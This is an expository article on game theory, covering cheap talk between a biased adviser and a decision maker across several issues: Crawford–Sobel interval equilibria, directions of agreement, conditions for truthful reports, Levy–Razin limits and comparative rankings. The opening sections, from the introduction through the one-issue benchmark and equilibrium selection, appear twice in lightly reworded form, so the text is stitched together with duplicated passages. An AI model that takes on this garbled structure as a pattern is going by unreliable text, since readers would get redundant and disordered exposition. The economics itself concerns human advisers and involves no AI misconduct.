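# Strategic advice when adviser and decision maker disagree on several dimensions

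## What does it mean for an adviser to disagree on several dimensions?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that does not directly affect anyone's payoff, binds no one and cannot be verified. A message therefore matters only through its effect on what the listener believes. In the standard model, an adviser (usually called the "sender") knows the facts and sends a message to a decision maker (the "receiver"), who then acts. Economists and political scientists use the model to study lobbyists and legislators, stock analysts and investors, and managers and their superiors. They ask how much the decision maker can learn when the adviser wants her to choose a different action from the one she would choose if she knew everything he knows. In early work, the two parties mostly disagreed about a single number. Real decisions usually cover several issues, and the parties may disagree by different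 amounts, or in different ways, on each.

Suppose a mayor must set next year's budgets for roads and parks, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. She asks the head of public works, who knows how much each needs. He likes building roads, so he would always spend 0.3 more on them than the mayor would if she knew the needs too. On parks, he would spend 0.1 more. The mayor knows these leanings but not how much roads and parks need.

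The facts form a state θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the right amount for each line, and the mayor chooses an action a = (a₁, a₂). Her ideal action is θ, while the adviser's is θ + b. The bias vector b = (0.3, 0.1) is the gap between the two ideals.

### Equilibrium, babbling and revelation

A message's meaning depends on who sends it and when, so the theory is based on an equilibrium, in which the adviser and the decision maker each follow a rule that is optimal given the other's. In every state, the adviser sends a message that leads to the action he likes best among those he can induce. The decision maker takes the best action given her beliefs, which she forms by Bayes' rule from the adviser's actual behavior.

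Standard cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages carry no information and the decision maker ignores them. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) shows that the adviser loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to the facts if the decision maker ignores every message, and that she is right to ignore such messages. This equilibrium exists even when the two parties want exactly the same thing. In an influential equilibrium, different messages lead to different actions. Full revelation is an equilibrium in which the decision maker learns the state exactly, whatever it is.

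*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) compares cheap talk with related settings to show that the difficulty comes from a lack of commitment. If the decision maker could promise in advance how she would respond to each message, she would be delegating, within limits. If the adviser could promise in advance what he would disclose in each state, the setting would be Bayesian persuasion. If documents made some messages impossible to send falsely, the parties would have verifiable information. In cheap talk, neither party can make such promises, and the adviser can send any message whether or not it is true.

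### The benchmark with one issue

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved the problem for a single issue. In the textbook version, θ is one number with a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. If the decision maker takes action a, her loss is (a − θ)² and the adviser's is (a − θ − b)², with b above zero. Both want a higher action when θ is higher, but the adviser always wants an action b higher than the decision maker does. With squared losses, her best action is the average value of θ given what she has heard, and her expected loss is the residual variance, the variance of θ that remains after the message. If she hears nothing useful, she chooses 1/2 and expects to lose 1/12, about 0.083.

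Suppose b = 1/10 and the decision maker takes exact reports at face value. When θ is 0.5, the adviser wants 0.6, so he reports 0.6. She can foresee this and subtract 0.1 from whatever she hears, but then he can get what he wants by reporting 0.7. *Comparative Cheap Talk*, a set of slides by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, describes how he exaggerates more and she discounts more until exact reporting breaks down. Formally, full revelation requires that the adviser in state θ never prefer the action that belongs to another state θ′, so b² ≤ (θ′ − θ − b)² must hold for every pair of states. When θ′ = θ + b, the right-hand side is zero, so the condition fails for any bias above zero. In states so high that θ + b lies off the scale, he cannot make this particular misreport, but full revelation still fails because the condition is violated in the other states.

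The adviser is also worse off under babbling. His loss is 0.083 + 0.01, or about 0.093, compared with b² = 0.01 if he told the truth and she believed him. He would prefer to commit to telling the truth, but he has no way to do so.

The result depends on a continuous scale. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0 the adviser gains by claiming 1/4, since that puts the action 1/16 from his ideal instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, that lie would put the action further from his ideal than the truth would. Since he has no smaller lie available, honest reporting would still be an equilibrium.

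Coarse statements work for the same reason. Suppose b is still 0.1 and the adviser says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The decision maker chooses 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, if he says "below", and 0.65, the middle of the upper one, if he says "above". At θ = 0.3, the adviser's ideal action is 0.4, so he is indifferent between the two, which are each 0.25 away. At θ = 0.2, he wants 0.3. He would like an action higher than 0.15, but the only alternative is 0.65, which is much too high. He therefore tells the truth, as does every other type of adviser on either side of the cut. The decision maker's residual variance falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, about 0.031.

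The adviser must be indifferent between the two actions when the state is exactly at the cut, and this determines where the cut is. If the cut is at x, the actions are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, so x + b must be halfway between them, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b. The lower interval shrinks to nothing at b = 1/4, and for b at or above that value the only equilibrium is babbling. With more intervals, the same condition makes each one 4b longer than the one below it, so low claims are more precise than high ones. N intervals therefore fit into [0, 1] only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

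| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Cuts | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that under their assumptions, which cover much more than squared losses, every equilibrium takes this interval form. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

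Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, so we need a way to choose among equilibria. Before θ is known, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, because the decision maker's expected loss is the residual variance and the adviser's is that variance plus a constant b². Sobel also reports a test that he developed with Chen and Kartik: an adviser who observes the lowest possible state should not wish that he could prove it. At b = 1/10 and θ = 0, the adviser's ideal action is 0.1. If he could prove the state, the decision maker would choose 0, and the adviser's loss would be 0.01. Babbling fails the test because it leads to action 1/2 and a loss of 0.16, while the two-interval equilibrium passes with action 0.15 and a loss of 0.0025. I think this is a reason to focus on the most informative equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that real people will find it.

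## What does it mean for an adviser to disagree on several dimensions?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that binds no one, can't be verified and has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. A message matters only through its effect on what the listener believes. In the standard model, an adviser (called the "sender" in most of the literature) knows the facts and sends a message to a decision maker (the "receiver"), who then acts. Economists and political scientists use the model to study lobbyists and legislators, stock analysts and investors, and managers and their superiors. They ask how much the decision maker can learn from an adviser who wants her to act differently from how she would if she knew everything he knows. In early work, the two parties mostly disagreed about a single number. Real decisions usually cover several issues, and the parties may disagree by different amounts,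 or in different ways, on each.

For example, a mayor must set next year's budgets for roads and parks. She asks the head of public works, who knows how much each needs. He likes building roads. With each budget measured on a scale from 0 to 1, he would always spend 0.3 more on roads and 0.1 more on parks than the mayor would choose with full knowledge. The mayor knows these differences, but she doesn't know how much roads and parks need.

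The facts form a state θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the right amount for each line, and the mayor chooses an action a = (a₁, a₂). Her ideal action is θ and the adviser's is θ + b, where the bias vector b = (0.3, 0.1) is the gap between the two ideals.

### Equilibrium, babbling and revelation

In this theory, an equilibrium consists of a rule for the adviser and a rule for the decision maker, each optimal given the other. In every state, the adviser sends a message that leads to the action he likes best among those he can induce. The decision maker takes the best action given her beliefs, which she forms by Bayes' rule from how the adviser actually behaves.

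Standard cheap talk always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's messages convey no information and the decision maker ignores them. Sobel (2007) explains why in *Signaling Games*. If the decision maker ignores every message, the adviser loses nothing by sending messages unrelated to the facts, and if his messages are unrelated to the facts, she is right to ignore them. This equilibrium exists even when the two want exactly the same thing. In an influential equilibrium, different messages lead to different actions. In a full revelation equilibrium, the decision maker learns the state exactly, whatever it is.

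Much of the difficulty comes from a lack of commitment, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* by comparing cheap talk with related models. In cheap talk, neither party can commit to a strategy in advance, and the adviser's claims are not verifiable. If the decision maker could commit to how she would respond to each message, she would be delegating the decision within limits. If the adviser could commit to what he would disclose in each state, the model would be Bayesian persuasion. If he had to document his claims, so that the facts limited what he could say, the model would be one of verifiable information.

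### The benchmark with one issue

Crawford and Sobel (1982) solved the problem for a single issue in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the textbook version, θ is one number with a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The decision maker's loss from action a is (a − θ)², and the adviser's is (a − θ − b)², where b > 0. Both want a higher action when θ is higher, but the adviser always prefers an action higher by b than the decision maker does. Her best action is the average value of θ given what she has heard, and her expected loss is the residual variance, the uncertainty that remains after the message. If she hears nothing useful, she chooses 1/2 and her expected loss is 1/12, about 0.083.

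Suppose b = 1/10 and the decision maker takes exact reports at face value. When θ is 0.5, the adviser wants 0.6, so he reports 0.6. If she foresees this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, he can still get 0.6 by reporting 0.7. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in their lecture slides *Comparative Cheap Talk*, describe how he exaggerates more and she discounts more until exact reporting breaks down. Full revelation requires that the adviser in state θ never prefer the action that belongs to another state θ′, so b² ≤ (θ′ − θ − b)² must hold for every pair of states. When θ′ = θ + b, the right-hand side is zero, so any bias above zero rules out full revelation.

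Babbling hurts the adviser too. If he told the truth and she believed him, his loss would be b² = 0.01. Under babbling it is 0.083 + 0.01, or about 0.093. He would gladly commit to telling the truth, but he has no way to make such a commitment.

The result relies on a continuous scale. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, the adviser gains by claiming 1/4, because the action is then 1/16 from his ideal instead of 3/16. If the bias were below 1/8, this lie, the smallest possible exaggeration, would overshoot his ideal by more than the truth falls short of it, so he would do better to report honestly.

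Coarse statements work for a similar reason. On the same continuous scale, again with b = 0.1, the adviser might say only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The decision maker then chooses 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above", the midpoints of the two intervals. At θ = 0.3, the adviser's ideal action is 0.4, which is 0.25 from either choice, so he is indifferent. At θ = 0.2, his ideal is 0.3. He would prefer an action somewhat higher than 0.15, but the only alternative is 0.65, which is much too high, so he tells the truth. The decision maker's residual variance falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, about 0.031.

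If the cut is at x, the two actions are x/2 and (1 + x)/2. The adviser must be indifferent between them when the state is x, so x + b must be halfway between them, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b. At b = 1/4 the lower interval has zero length, and for larger b only the babbling equilibrium exists. With more intervals, the same condition requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one below it, so low claims are more precise than high ones. N intervals therefore fit into [0, 1] only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

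| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Cuts | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that essentially every equilibrium takes this interval form, under assumptions that cover much more than squared losses. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original existence proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands.)

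Babbling is an equilibrium at every bias, so when there are others, it is unclear which to expect. Before the adviser learns θ, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, because the decision maker's expected loss is the residual variance and the adviser's is the same plus a constant b². Sobel also describes a test, which an equilibrium passes if an adviser who observes the lowest possible state does not wish he could prove it. At b = 1/10 and θ = 0, the adviser's ideal action is 0.1. If he could prove the state, the action would be 0 and his loss 0.01. Babbling fails the test because it leads to action 1/2 and a loss of 0.16, while the two-interval equilibrium passes because it leads to action 0.15 and a loss of 0.0025. This is a reason to focus on the most informative equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that real people will reach it.

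### Three ways to disagree about a vector

Suppose the mayor treats her two budget lines as separate conversations, and the needs of roads and parks are independent and uniformly distributed. The bias on roads is 0.3, which exceeds 1/4, so she learns nothing about them. The bias on parks is 0.1, so she learns whether the need is below or above 0.3. Her expected loss over both lines is about 0.114, against 0.167 with no advice. If the needs are not independent, and towns with bad roads also tend to have neglected parks, a statement about parks changes her estimate for roads as well. The adviser will take this spillover into account when he talks about parks.

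But the adviser doesn't have to report on each dimension separately. He can talk about the total, the difference, or which of the two is in worse shape. What he can credibly say depends on the form of the disagreement, and the literature covers three main forms.

The mayor's adviser has a shifted ideal point. His loss is the sum over issues of (aₖ − θₖ − bₖ)², which is the Crawford–Sobel loss with a separate bias bₖ for each issue. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) uses a slightly more general version that also multiplies each issue's squared error by the adviser's own weight for that issue.

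An adviser and a decision maker can disagree even when the bias is zero, because they may weight errors differently. In the model in *Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid 2026), both want a = θ, but the adviser's loss is (a − θ)ᵀS(a − θ) and the decision maker's is (a − θ)ᵀR(a − θ), where the matrices S and R record how much each party minds each kind of error. In the paper's example, a school board puts weight 98 on getting the curriculum right and 2 on staffing, while the union head who advises it puts 100 on staffing and next to nothing on the curriculum. An error of 0.1 on the curriculum gives the board a loss of 0.98 and the union head almost none, whereas the same error on staffing gives the board a loss of 0.02 and the union head a loss of 1. If the board can absorb everything he knows, the difference is harmless, since both prefer no error. It matters when the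 board can act on only part of what he knows, because some error then remains and they disagree about where it should fall.

An adviser with state-independent preferences cares only about the decision maker's action, not about the facts (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020). *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, studies experts of this kind. The usual example is a seller who wants a sale whatever the buyer needs. With one issue and an adviser who always wants a higher action, cheap talk cannot influence the decision maker, because if two messages led to different actions, he would send the one with the higher action in every state. With several issues, he can trade off one against another.

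When the adviser's ideal point is shifted very far from the decision maker's, the adviser's preferences are nearly state-independent. The adviser's quadratic loss expands to |b|² − 2b·(a − θ) + |a − θ|², where b·(a − θ) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term is constant. As b grows, the middle term becomes much larger than the last, and the only part of it that the decision maker can affect is b·a, which does not depend on θ. For example, an adviser who wants far more road spending than the mayor behaves much like one who wants the maximum.

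### Size and direction

On a graph of the mayor's problem, roads run along the horizontal axis and parks along the vertical axis. The true state is a point θ, and the adviser's ideal lies 0.3 to the right of it and 0.1 above it. The arrow from θ to that ideal is b. Its length, √(0.3² + 0.1²) or about 0.32, is the size of the disagreement, and its direction is mostly towards roads.

If the mayor moves from her own ideal, θ, along the arrow, adding 0.03 to roads and 0.01 to parks, the adviser's loss drops from 0.100 to 0.081. If she instead takes a step of the same length along the line through θ at right angles to the arrow, adding 0.01 to roads and cutting 0.03 from parks, his loss rises slightly, to 0.101. This line is a direction of agreement, meaning a direction at right angles to b, along which a small move away from the decision maker's ideal brings the adviser no gain.

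The mayor and the adviser agree on roads minus three times parks. The mayor wants a₁ − 3a₂ to equal θ₁ − 3θ₂. The adviser wants it to equal (θ₁ + 0.3) − 3(θ₂ + 0.1), which is the same number because his two biases cancel. Levy and Razin make this point geometrically in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. If the decision maker can choose only points on one line at right angles to b, the point nearest to the state is also the point nearest to the adviser's ideal, however long b is. They also show that the adviser may still not be believable on this quantity, because information about it can affect the part of the decision where the two conflict.

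With a single issue, no direction is perpendicular to the adviser's bias. He wants either more or less than the decision maker, by some amount. Reducing a decision on several issues to one number can therefore mislead badly. Suppose the mayor has a second adviser, with b = (0.3, −0.3), who would take money from parks to pay for roads. On roads alone, he has the same bias as the head of public works. On the total budget, the head of public works is 0.4 too high, while the second adviser has no bias because the total is his direction of agreement. Yet the second adviser's ideal is further from the mayor's (0.42 against 0.32).

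The one-issue model led scholars of the United States Congress to expect that a committee with extreme preferences would be a poor source of information for the chamber. Yet Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, cites a count that found a statistically significant ideological bias in about a third of committees. The paper opens with the 1977 House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which carmakers argued almost entirely about jobs and environmentalists about health. Both sides were strongly biased, but a good deal of information still got through. In the published version, Battaglini (2002) argues that what matters is the local shape of the advisers' indifference curves, the sets of outcomes that each adviser likes equally well, rather than the size of the conflict. On the mayor's sheet of paper, these curves are circles around the adviser's ideal, and the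 circle through θ runs along the direction of agreement at that point. His result requires more than one adviser. Levy and Razin reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for a single adviser with a very large bias.

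## What can a single biased adviser be believed about?

The mayor and her head of public works agree on roads minus three times parks, but she can't necessarily believe what he tells her about it. Whether he gains from lying depends on how the needs of roads and parks are distributed, as well as on his biases.

The easiest case is an adviser with no bias on one issue. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) contains an example with bias b = (0.3, 0), where θ₁ and θ₂ are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The adviser reports θ₂ exactly and says nothing about θ₁, and the decision maker chooses a₁ = 1/2 and a₂ = θ₂. The adviser tells the truth because a lie would move only a₂, which is already where he wants it.

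### A truthful report at any size of bias

Suppose that the adviser is biased on both issues, with b = (2, 1), and that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The direction (1, −2) is at right angles to b, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The adviser reports one number, m = θ₁ − 2θ₂.

With normal variables, the decision maker's best estimate of each θ is m times that θ's covariance with m, divided by the variance of m. The covariances are 1 for θ₁ and −2 for θ₂, and the variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so she chooses a₁ = m/5 and a₂ = −2m/5.

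If she believes him, the adviser can report any number r he likes, and his loss is (r/5 − θ₁ − 2)² + (−2r/5 − θ₂ − 1)². Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

(r/5 − θ₁ − 2) − 2(−2r/5 − θ₂ − 1) = 0, or r = θ₁ − 2θ₂ + (2 − 2).

The biases cancel, so the adviser does best by telling the truth. The same would hold with b = (200, 100), because the last bracket would be 200 − 200. The decision maker's residual variance falls from 1 to 0.8 on the first issue and from 1 to 0.2 on the second. The adviser's expected loss falls from 7 to 6.

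Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, explain this by rotating the axes so that one number describes the state at right angles to b and another describes it along b. Both parties' losses remain quadratic, and the whole bias falls on the second number, so the parties agree completely about the first. When the issues are independent normals with equal variances, the two new numbers are also independent, and the problem splits into two separate communication problems, one for each number.

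The adviser can also report which of several coarse intervals contains the second number. With a normal distribution, an equilibrium exists for any number of intervals. In this example, though, the report is almost worthless because his bias along b is √5 standard deviations. That bias puts every boundary between intervals more than 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the top interval covers all but a few states in a million.

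The adviser can reveal more when there are more issues. Kazıklı and colleagues show that with n independent normal issues of equal variance, he can reveal n − 1 directions exactly. For example, if he wants the same amount extra on each of 100 issues, he can state every difference between them and withhold only the average. The loss per issue from withholding the average shrinks towards zero as n grows.

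### Why exact reports need a right angle

Suppose a and a′ are two actions that occur in equilibrium. The states in which the adviser is indifferent between them form a straight line (or a plane, with more issues) at right angles to the segment from a to a′. His bias shifts this line away from the midpoint. But each action is the average of the states that lead to it, so it must lie on its own side of the line. Kazıklı and colleagues show that this requires

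2|(a′ − a)·b| ≤ |a′ − a|².

If the segment makes an angle φ with b, the two actions must be at least 2|b||cos φ| apart. For b = (2, 1), whose length is 2.24, actions that differ along b must be at least 4.47 apart. At 60 degrees to b the minimum is 2.24, and at right angles there is no minimum. An exact report requires a continuous range of actions, which can therefore only run at right angles to b. This holds for every distribution of the state.

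The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It ensures only that the actions are far enough apart for the adviser to separate them. The decision maker must also want to choose those actions after hearing the message.

### Spillovers

Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ have a correlation of 0.5, with b = (2, 1) and variances of 1 as before. The adviser again reports m = θ₁ − 2θ₂. This report's covariance with θ₁ is now 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, its covariance with θ₂ is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and its variance is 3. The decision maker chooses a₁ = 0 and a₂ = −m/2.

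The report no longer affects the first action. A high m suggests that θ₁ is high, but it also suggests that θ₂ is low, and because θ₁ and θ₂ are positively correlated, a low θ₂ is evidence of a low θ₁. In this example, these two effects on the estimate of θ₁ cancel exactly.

The adviser now controls only a₂. He wants a₂ = θ₂ + 1, so he sends −2θ₂ − 2 instead of the truth. When both facts are zero, an honest report of 0 leads to the action (0, 0) and gives him a loss of 4 + 1 = 5. A report of −2 leads to (0, 1) and a loss of 4. If the decision maker anticipates this and works out θ₂ from the report, the adviser has a reason to exaggerate further, as with a single issue.

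With a smaller correlation, the adviser would shift his report less, but the equilibrium would still break. At a correlation of 0.1, he would shift it by 0.32 on average, compared with a standard deviation of about 2.1 for m. The shift is proportional to the bias, so with b = (20, 10) it would be 3.2.

The mayor's problem has independent issues and fails anyway, because the needs of roads and parks are uniform rather than normal. If her adviser truthfully reported m = θ₁ − 3θ₂, she would respond like this:

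| Report m | Roads | Parks | 0.3 × roads + 0.1 × parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

She learns nothing about roads from a report between −2 and 0, because every value of θ₁ remains equally likely. The report affects only the parks budget, on which he has a bias of 0.1. If both needs are 0.5, the truthful report is −1, and she gives parks 0.5. If he reports −1.3 instead, she gives parks 0.6, which is the amount he wants.

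The last column of the table is a·b, the part of the decision on which the two conflict. For truthful reporting, this column would have to be constant. Kazıklı and colleagues work out when that happens for two independent issues with the same distribution:

| Biases | Distributions that allow an exact linear report |
|---|---|
| Zero on one issue | All |
| Equal and opposite | All |
| Equal | Those symmetric around their mean |
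| Any others | Normal only |

If the adviser's biases on the two issues are equal and opposite, he reports the total. Whatever the distribution, the decision maker splits the total evenly between the issues and learns nothing about which is larger. If the biases are equal, the adviser reports the difference, and it matters whether the distribution is symmetric. Suppose each θ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long upper tail. When the difference is d, the expected total is 1 + |d|, because a large gap usually means that one θ is very large. An adviser who wants more of both would therefore overstate the gap.

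### The condition for normal states

When the state is normally distributed, there is a simple test that works for any number of issues and any weights. The version below is a new calculation, not a published theorem. Let the state θ have mean zero and covariance matrix V, and let the adviser's loss be (a − θ − b)ᵀS(a − θ − b), where S is a symmetric positive definite matrix that measures how much he minds each kind of error. He reports m = p·θ for some vector p.

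1. The decision maker chooses a = km, where k = Vp/(pᵀVp).
2. If the adviser reports r, the action is kr. His loss is lowest at r = kᵀS(θ + b)/(kᵀSk).
3. For this to equal p·θ in every state, Sk must be a multiple of p, and kᵀSb must be zero.

The first requirement in step 3 means that SVp = λp for some number λ, so p must be an eigenvector of SV, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. The second requirement then becomes p·b = 0. If both conditions hold, step 2 gives r = p·θ, so they are sufficient as well as necessary.

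With uncorrelated issues of equal variance and equal weights, every vector is an eigenvector, so the right angle is the only remaining condition. With a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Neither is at right angles to (2, 1), so no truthful linear report exists for this adviser.

Kazıklı and colleagues prove the sufficient condition for two normal issues and equal weights in the form b₁b₂(σ₂² − σ₁²) + (b₁² − b₂²)c = 0, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances and c is the covariance. For b = (2, 1) and c = 0.5, the condition requires the variance of θ₁ to exceed that of θ₂ by 0.75. If the variances are 1.75 and 1, the decision maker responds to θ₁ − 2θ₂ exactly as she did when the issues were independent, and the adviser is truthful again.

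Unequal weights can cause the same problem as correlation. In the independent case with variances of 1, suppose the adviser cares twice as much about squared errors on the first issue as on the second. His best report is then (5/3)(θ₁ − θ₂ + 1) instead of θ₁ − 2θ₂. The decision maker's weights make no difference, because she chooses the average state given the message whatever they are.

### Coarse messages can survive

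The eigenvector test rules out truthful linear reports, but not every informative equilibrium. With b = (2, 1) and a correlation of 0.5, the adviser can still credibly say whether θ₁ − θ₂ is below −2.31. He wants this difference to be higher by 1, so he admits that it is very low only when the alternative message would put the actions even further from his ideal. He makes this admission in about 1% of states, and the decision maker's total residual variance falls only from 2 to 1.96.

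Coarse messages can do much better when the distribution is bounded. Levy and Razin give an example with b = (0.4, 0.3) and independent uniform issues. Each bias exceeds 1/4, so separate conversations about the two issues would produce only babbling. If the adviser instead says whether θ₂ exceeds θ₁ by more than 0.255, the decision maker chooses (0.25, 0.75) when it does and (0.60, 0.40) when it does not. He accepts a low action on one issue in return for a higher action on the other. Her total residual variance falls from 0.167 to 0.118. (The cut and actions printed in their 2004 draft do not leave the adviser indifferent at the cut, so these figures are recalculated.)

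### The limit on communication when the conflict is large

Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argue that spillovers between dimensions limit what the adviser can credibly communicate as the two parties' preferences move further apart. Their model has two dimensions, and the decision maker chooses her best estimate of the state. The adviser has lexicographic preferences, so he compares actions on one dimension first and considers the other only to break a tie.

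These preferences are close to those of an adviser with a very large bias, who cares more about a small difference in a·b than about any difference at right angles to b.

If two equilibrium actions differed on the dimension that comes first for the adviser, he would induce the higher one in every state. All equilibrium actions must therefore be equal on that dimension, so every message must leave the decision maker's estimate of b·θ unchanged. If that estimate does not depend on p·θ, he can report p·θ exactly. Otherwise, he can only report which interval p·θ falls in, and the effects of p·θ on her estimate of b·θ must average out within each interval.

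The number of intervals depends on the curve that gives the expected value of b·θ at each value of p·θ. If the curve crosses its overall average k times, the adviser can induce at most k actions. In the mayor's table, the last column starts at 0.10, rises to 0.23, falls to 0.17 and rises again to 0.30. It crosses the average of 0.20 three times, so an adviser with the same leanings and a very large bias could induce at most three actions. For correlated normal issues that fail the eigenvector test, the curve is a sloping straight line that crosses its average once, so there is only one action, which means babbling.

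Levy and Razin's (2007) *Supplement to “On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk”* extends the bound to advisers with an ordinary ideal point at θ + b. The state can take any value in the plane, and some extreme states may lead to extra actions even when b is long. Levy and Razin therefore count actions "up to ε", meaning the smallest number of actions that together occur with probability above 1 − ε. With the direction of b fixed, for any ε, every equilibrium has at most k actions in this sense once b is long enough.

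The correlated normal example shows how quickly the bound can take effect. With b = (2, 1), the adviser sends his rare message in about one state in 100. The same kind of equilibrium still exists after doubling b to (4, 2), but he sends the message in only about one state in 80,000.

### The stronger claim in the 2004 draft

Levy and Razin went further in their 2004 discussion paper, claiming that when the conflict is large enough, influential equilibria are non-generic, meaning that they depend on exact coincidences and disappear after a small change in the distribution, the adviser's weights or the direction of his bias. On this view, extra dimensions could not help when interests were too far apart. In the published abstract, they claim only that spillovers limit communication.

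The stronger claim is false as stated. If the bias in the uniform example is ten times as large, so that b = (4, 3), there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says whether the state lies above or below the line θ₂ = 0.773θ₁ + 0.346. The decision maker chooses (0.28, 0.78) if he says "above" and (0.58, 0.39) if he says "below". He says "above" in 28% of states, and her residual variance is 0.118, about the same as before. Increasing the bias further in the same direction barely moves the line.

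The draft's proof wrongly assumes that the adviser is indifferent between two actions when the state is midway between them. As the bias vector b grows, the segment between the actions approaches a right angle with b but need not reach it. When b is very long, even a tiny deviation from a right angle can put the states where the adviser is indifferent far from the midpoint. Kazıklı and colleagues also cite a supporting result from Sémirat (2019), which shows that when the state is uniformly distributed in two dimensions, an informative equilibrium with two messages exists for any bias vector.

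Exact reporting is fragile. With uniform issues and equal biases, the adviser can report θ₁ − θ₂ exactly however large the biases are, but a slight difference between his weights on the two issues destroys that equilibrium. Levy and Razin warn that the symmetric case, though tempting in applications, can mislead for this reason. Ranking the issues is one way to preserve some communication when the conflict is large. A second adviser can remove the spillover between issues by supplying the information that the first withholds.

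Commitment would also help, because the adviser reports truthfully if the decision maker can choose only actions on a line at right angles to b. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, she would promise to choose (m/5, −2m/5) after a report of m. Her total expected loss would be 1.4, compared with 2 under babbling. After hearing the truth, she could reduce this loss to 1.25 by breaking the promise and choosing (0, −m/2), so the adviser would not believe a promise that did not bind her.

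## When can a biased adviser credibly rank the issues?

A professor who wants all his students to find jobs gains nothing by calling them all excellent, because employers know he would say so whether or not it was true. If he says that one student is better than another, he helps the first at the expense of the second. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) call statements that rank issues against one another comparative cheap talk. They show that a decision maker can believe such a ranking even when the adviser is too biased for her to believe anything he says about any issue on its own.

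Their basic model treats all the issues alike. Each party's payoff is a sum over the issues, with the same payoff function for each one. With squared losses, the adviser therefore has the same bias and puts the same weight on every issue. The joint distribution of the states stays the same if the issues swap labels, so the decision maker has no reason in advance to expect one issue's state to be higher than another's. The states may still be correlated. The decision maker chooses a separate action for each issue, from the same range.

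### Why a false ranking does not pay

The proof relies on a property called supermodularity. A payoff function u(θ, a) is supermodular if the gain from taking a higher action a never shrinks as the state θ rises. Formally, for any two actions a > a′, the difference u(θ, a) − u(θ, a′) never falls as θ rises. A doctor and a patient can disagree about how much treatment is right in general and still both have supermodular payoffs, provided that each thinks extra treatment does more good in worse cases.

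Squared losses have this property whatever the adviser's bias b. If the action rises from a′ to a, the adviser's payoff changes by 2(a − a′)(θ + b) − (a² − a′²). This change grows with θ at the rate 2(a − a′), which does not depend on b.

Suppose there are two issues and the adviser says which has the higher state.

1. The decision maker takes action H on the issue he ranks higher and L on the other. If he is truthful, high states are more likely for the issue he ranks higher. Her own payoff is supermodular, so H is at least as large as L.
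2. Suppose that θ₁ > θ₂. The truth leads to H on issue 1 and L on issue 2, and the only lie available swaps these two actions. The adviser is therefore truthful if u(θ₁, H) + u(θ₂, L) ≥ u(θ₁, L) + u(θ₂, H).
3. This inequality rearranges to u(θ₁, H) − u(θ₁, L) ≥ u(θ₂, H) − u(θ₂, L), which is true because his payoff is supermodular.

With squared losses, the adviser's loss is 2(H − L)(θ₁ − θ₂) lower when he tells the truth than when he lies, and the bias cancels out. For example, let the states be independent and uniform on [0, 1], so H = 2/3 and L = 1/3, and let the adviser's bias be 0.5 on both issues. If the state is (0.9, 0.2), his ideal action is (1.4, 0.7). Telling the truth leads to the action (2/3, 1/3) and a loss of 0.67, while lying leads to (1/3, 2/3) and a loss of 1.14. He would prefer 2/3 on both issues, but no message leads to that.

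The same argument works for any number of issues. If the adviser has put two issues in the wrong order, he can do at least as well by swapping them, and he can repeat this until the whole ranking is correct. The argument also works for partial rankings, in which he sorts issues into groups of fixed sizes without ordering the issues in each group. For example, an analyst who must give exactly half of his stocks a "buy" rating can't add a stock to the "buy" group without removing another.

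The ranking remains credible when the states are correlated, although correlation made many of the exact reports in the previous section unreliable. When the biases are equal, the two parties disagree only about the sum of the actions, which is H + L whichever issue the adviser ranks first. A ranking is also credible with the exponential states of the previous section, where the adviser would not report the difference truthfully. If he can only say which state is larger, the decision maker chooses 1.5 for that issue and 0.5 for the other, so the adviser cannot overstate the gap.

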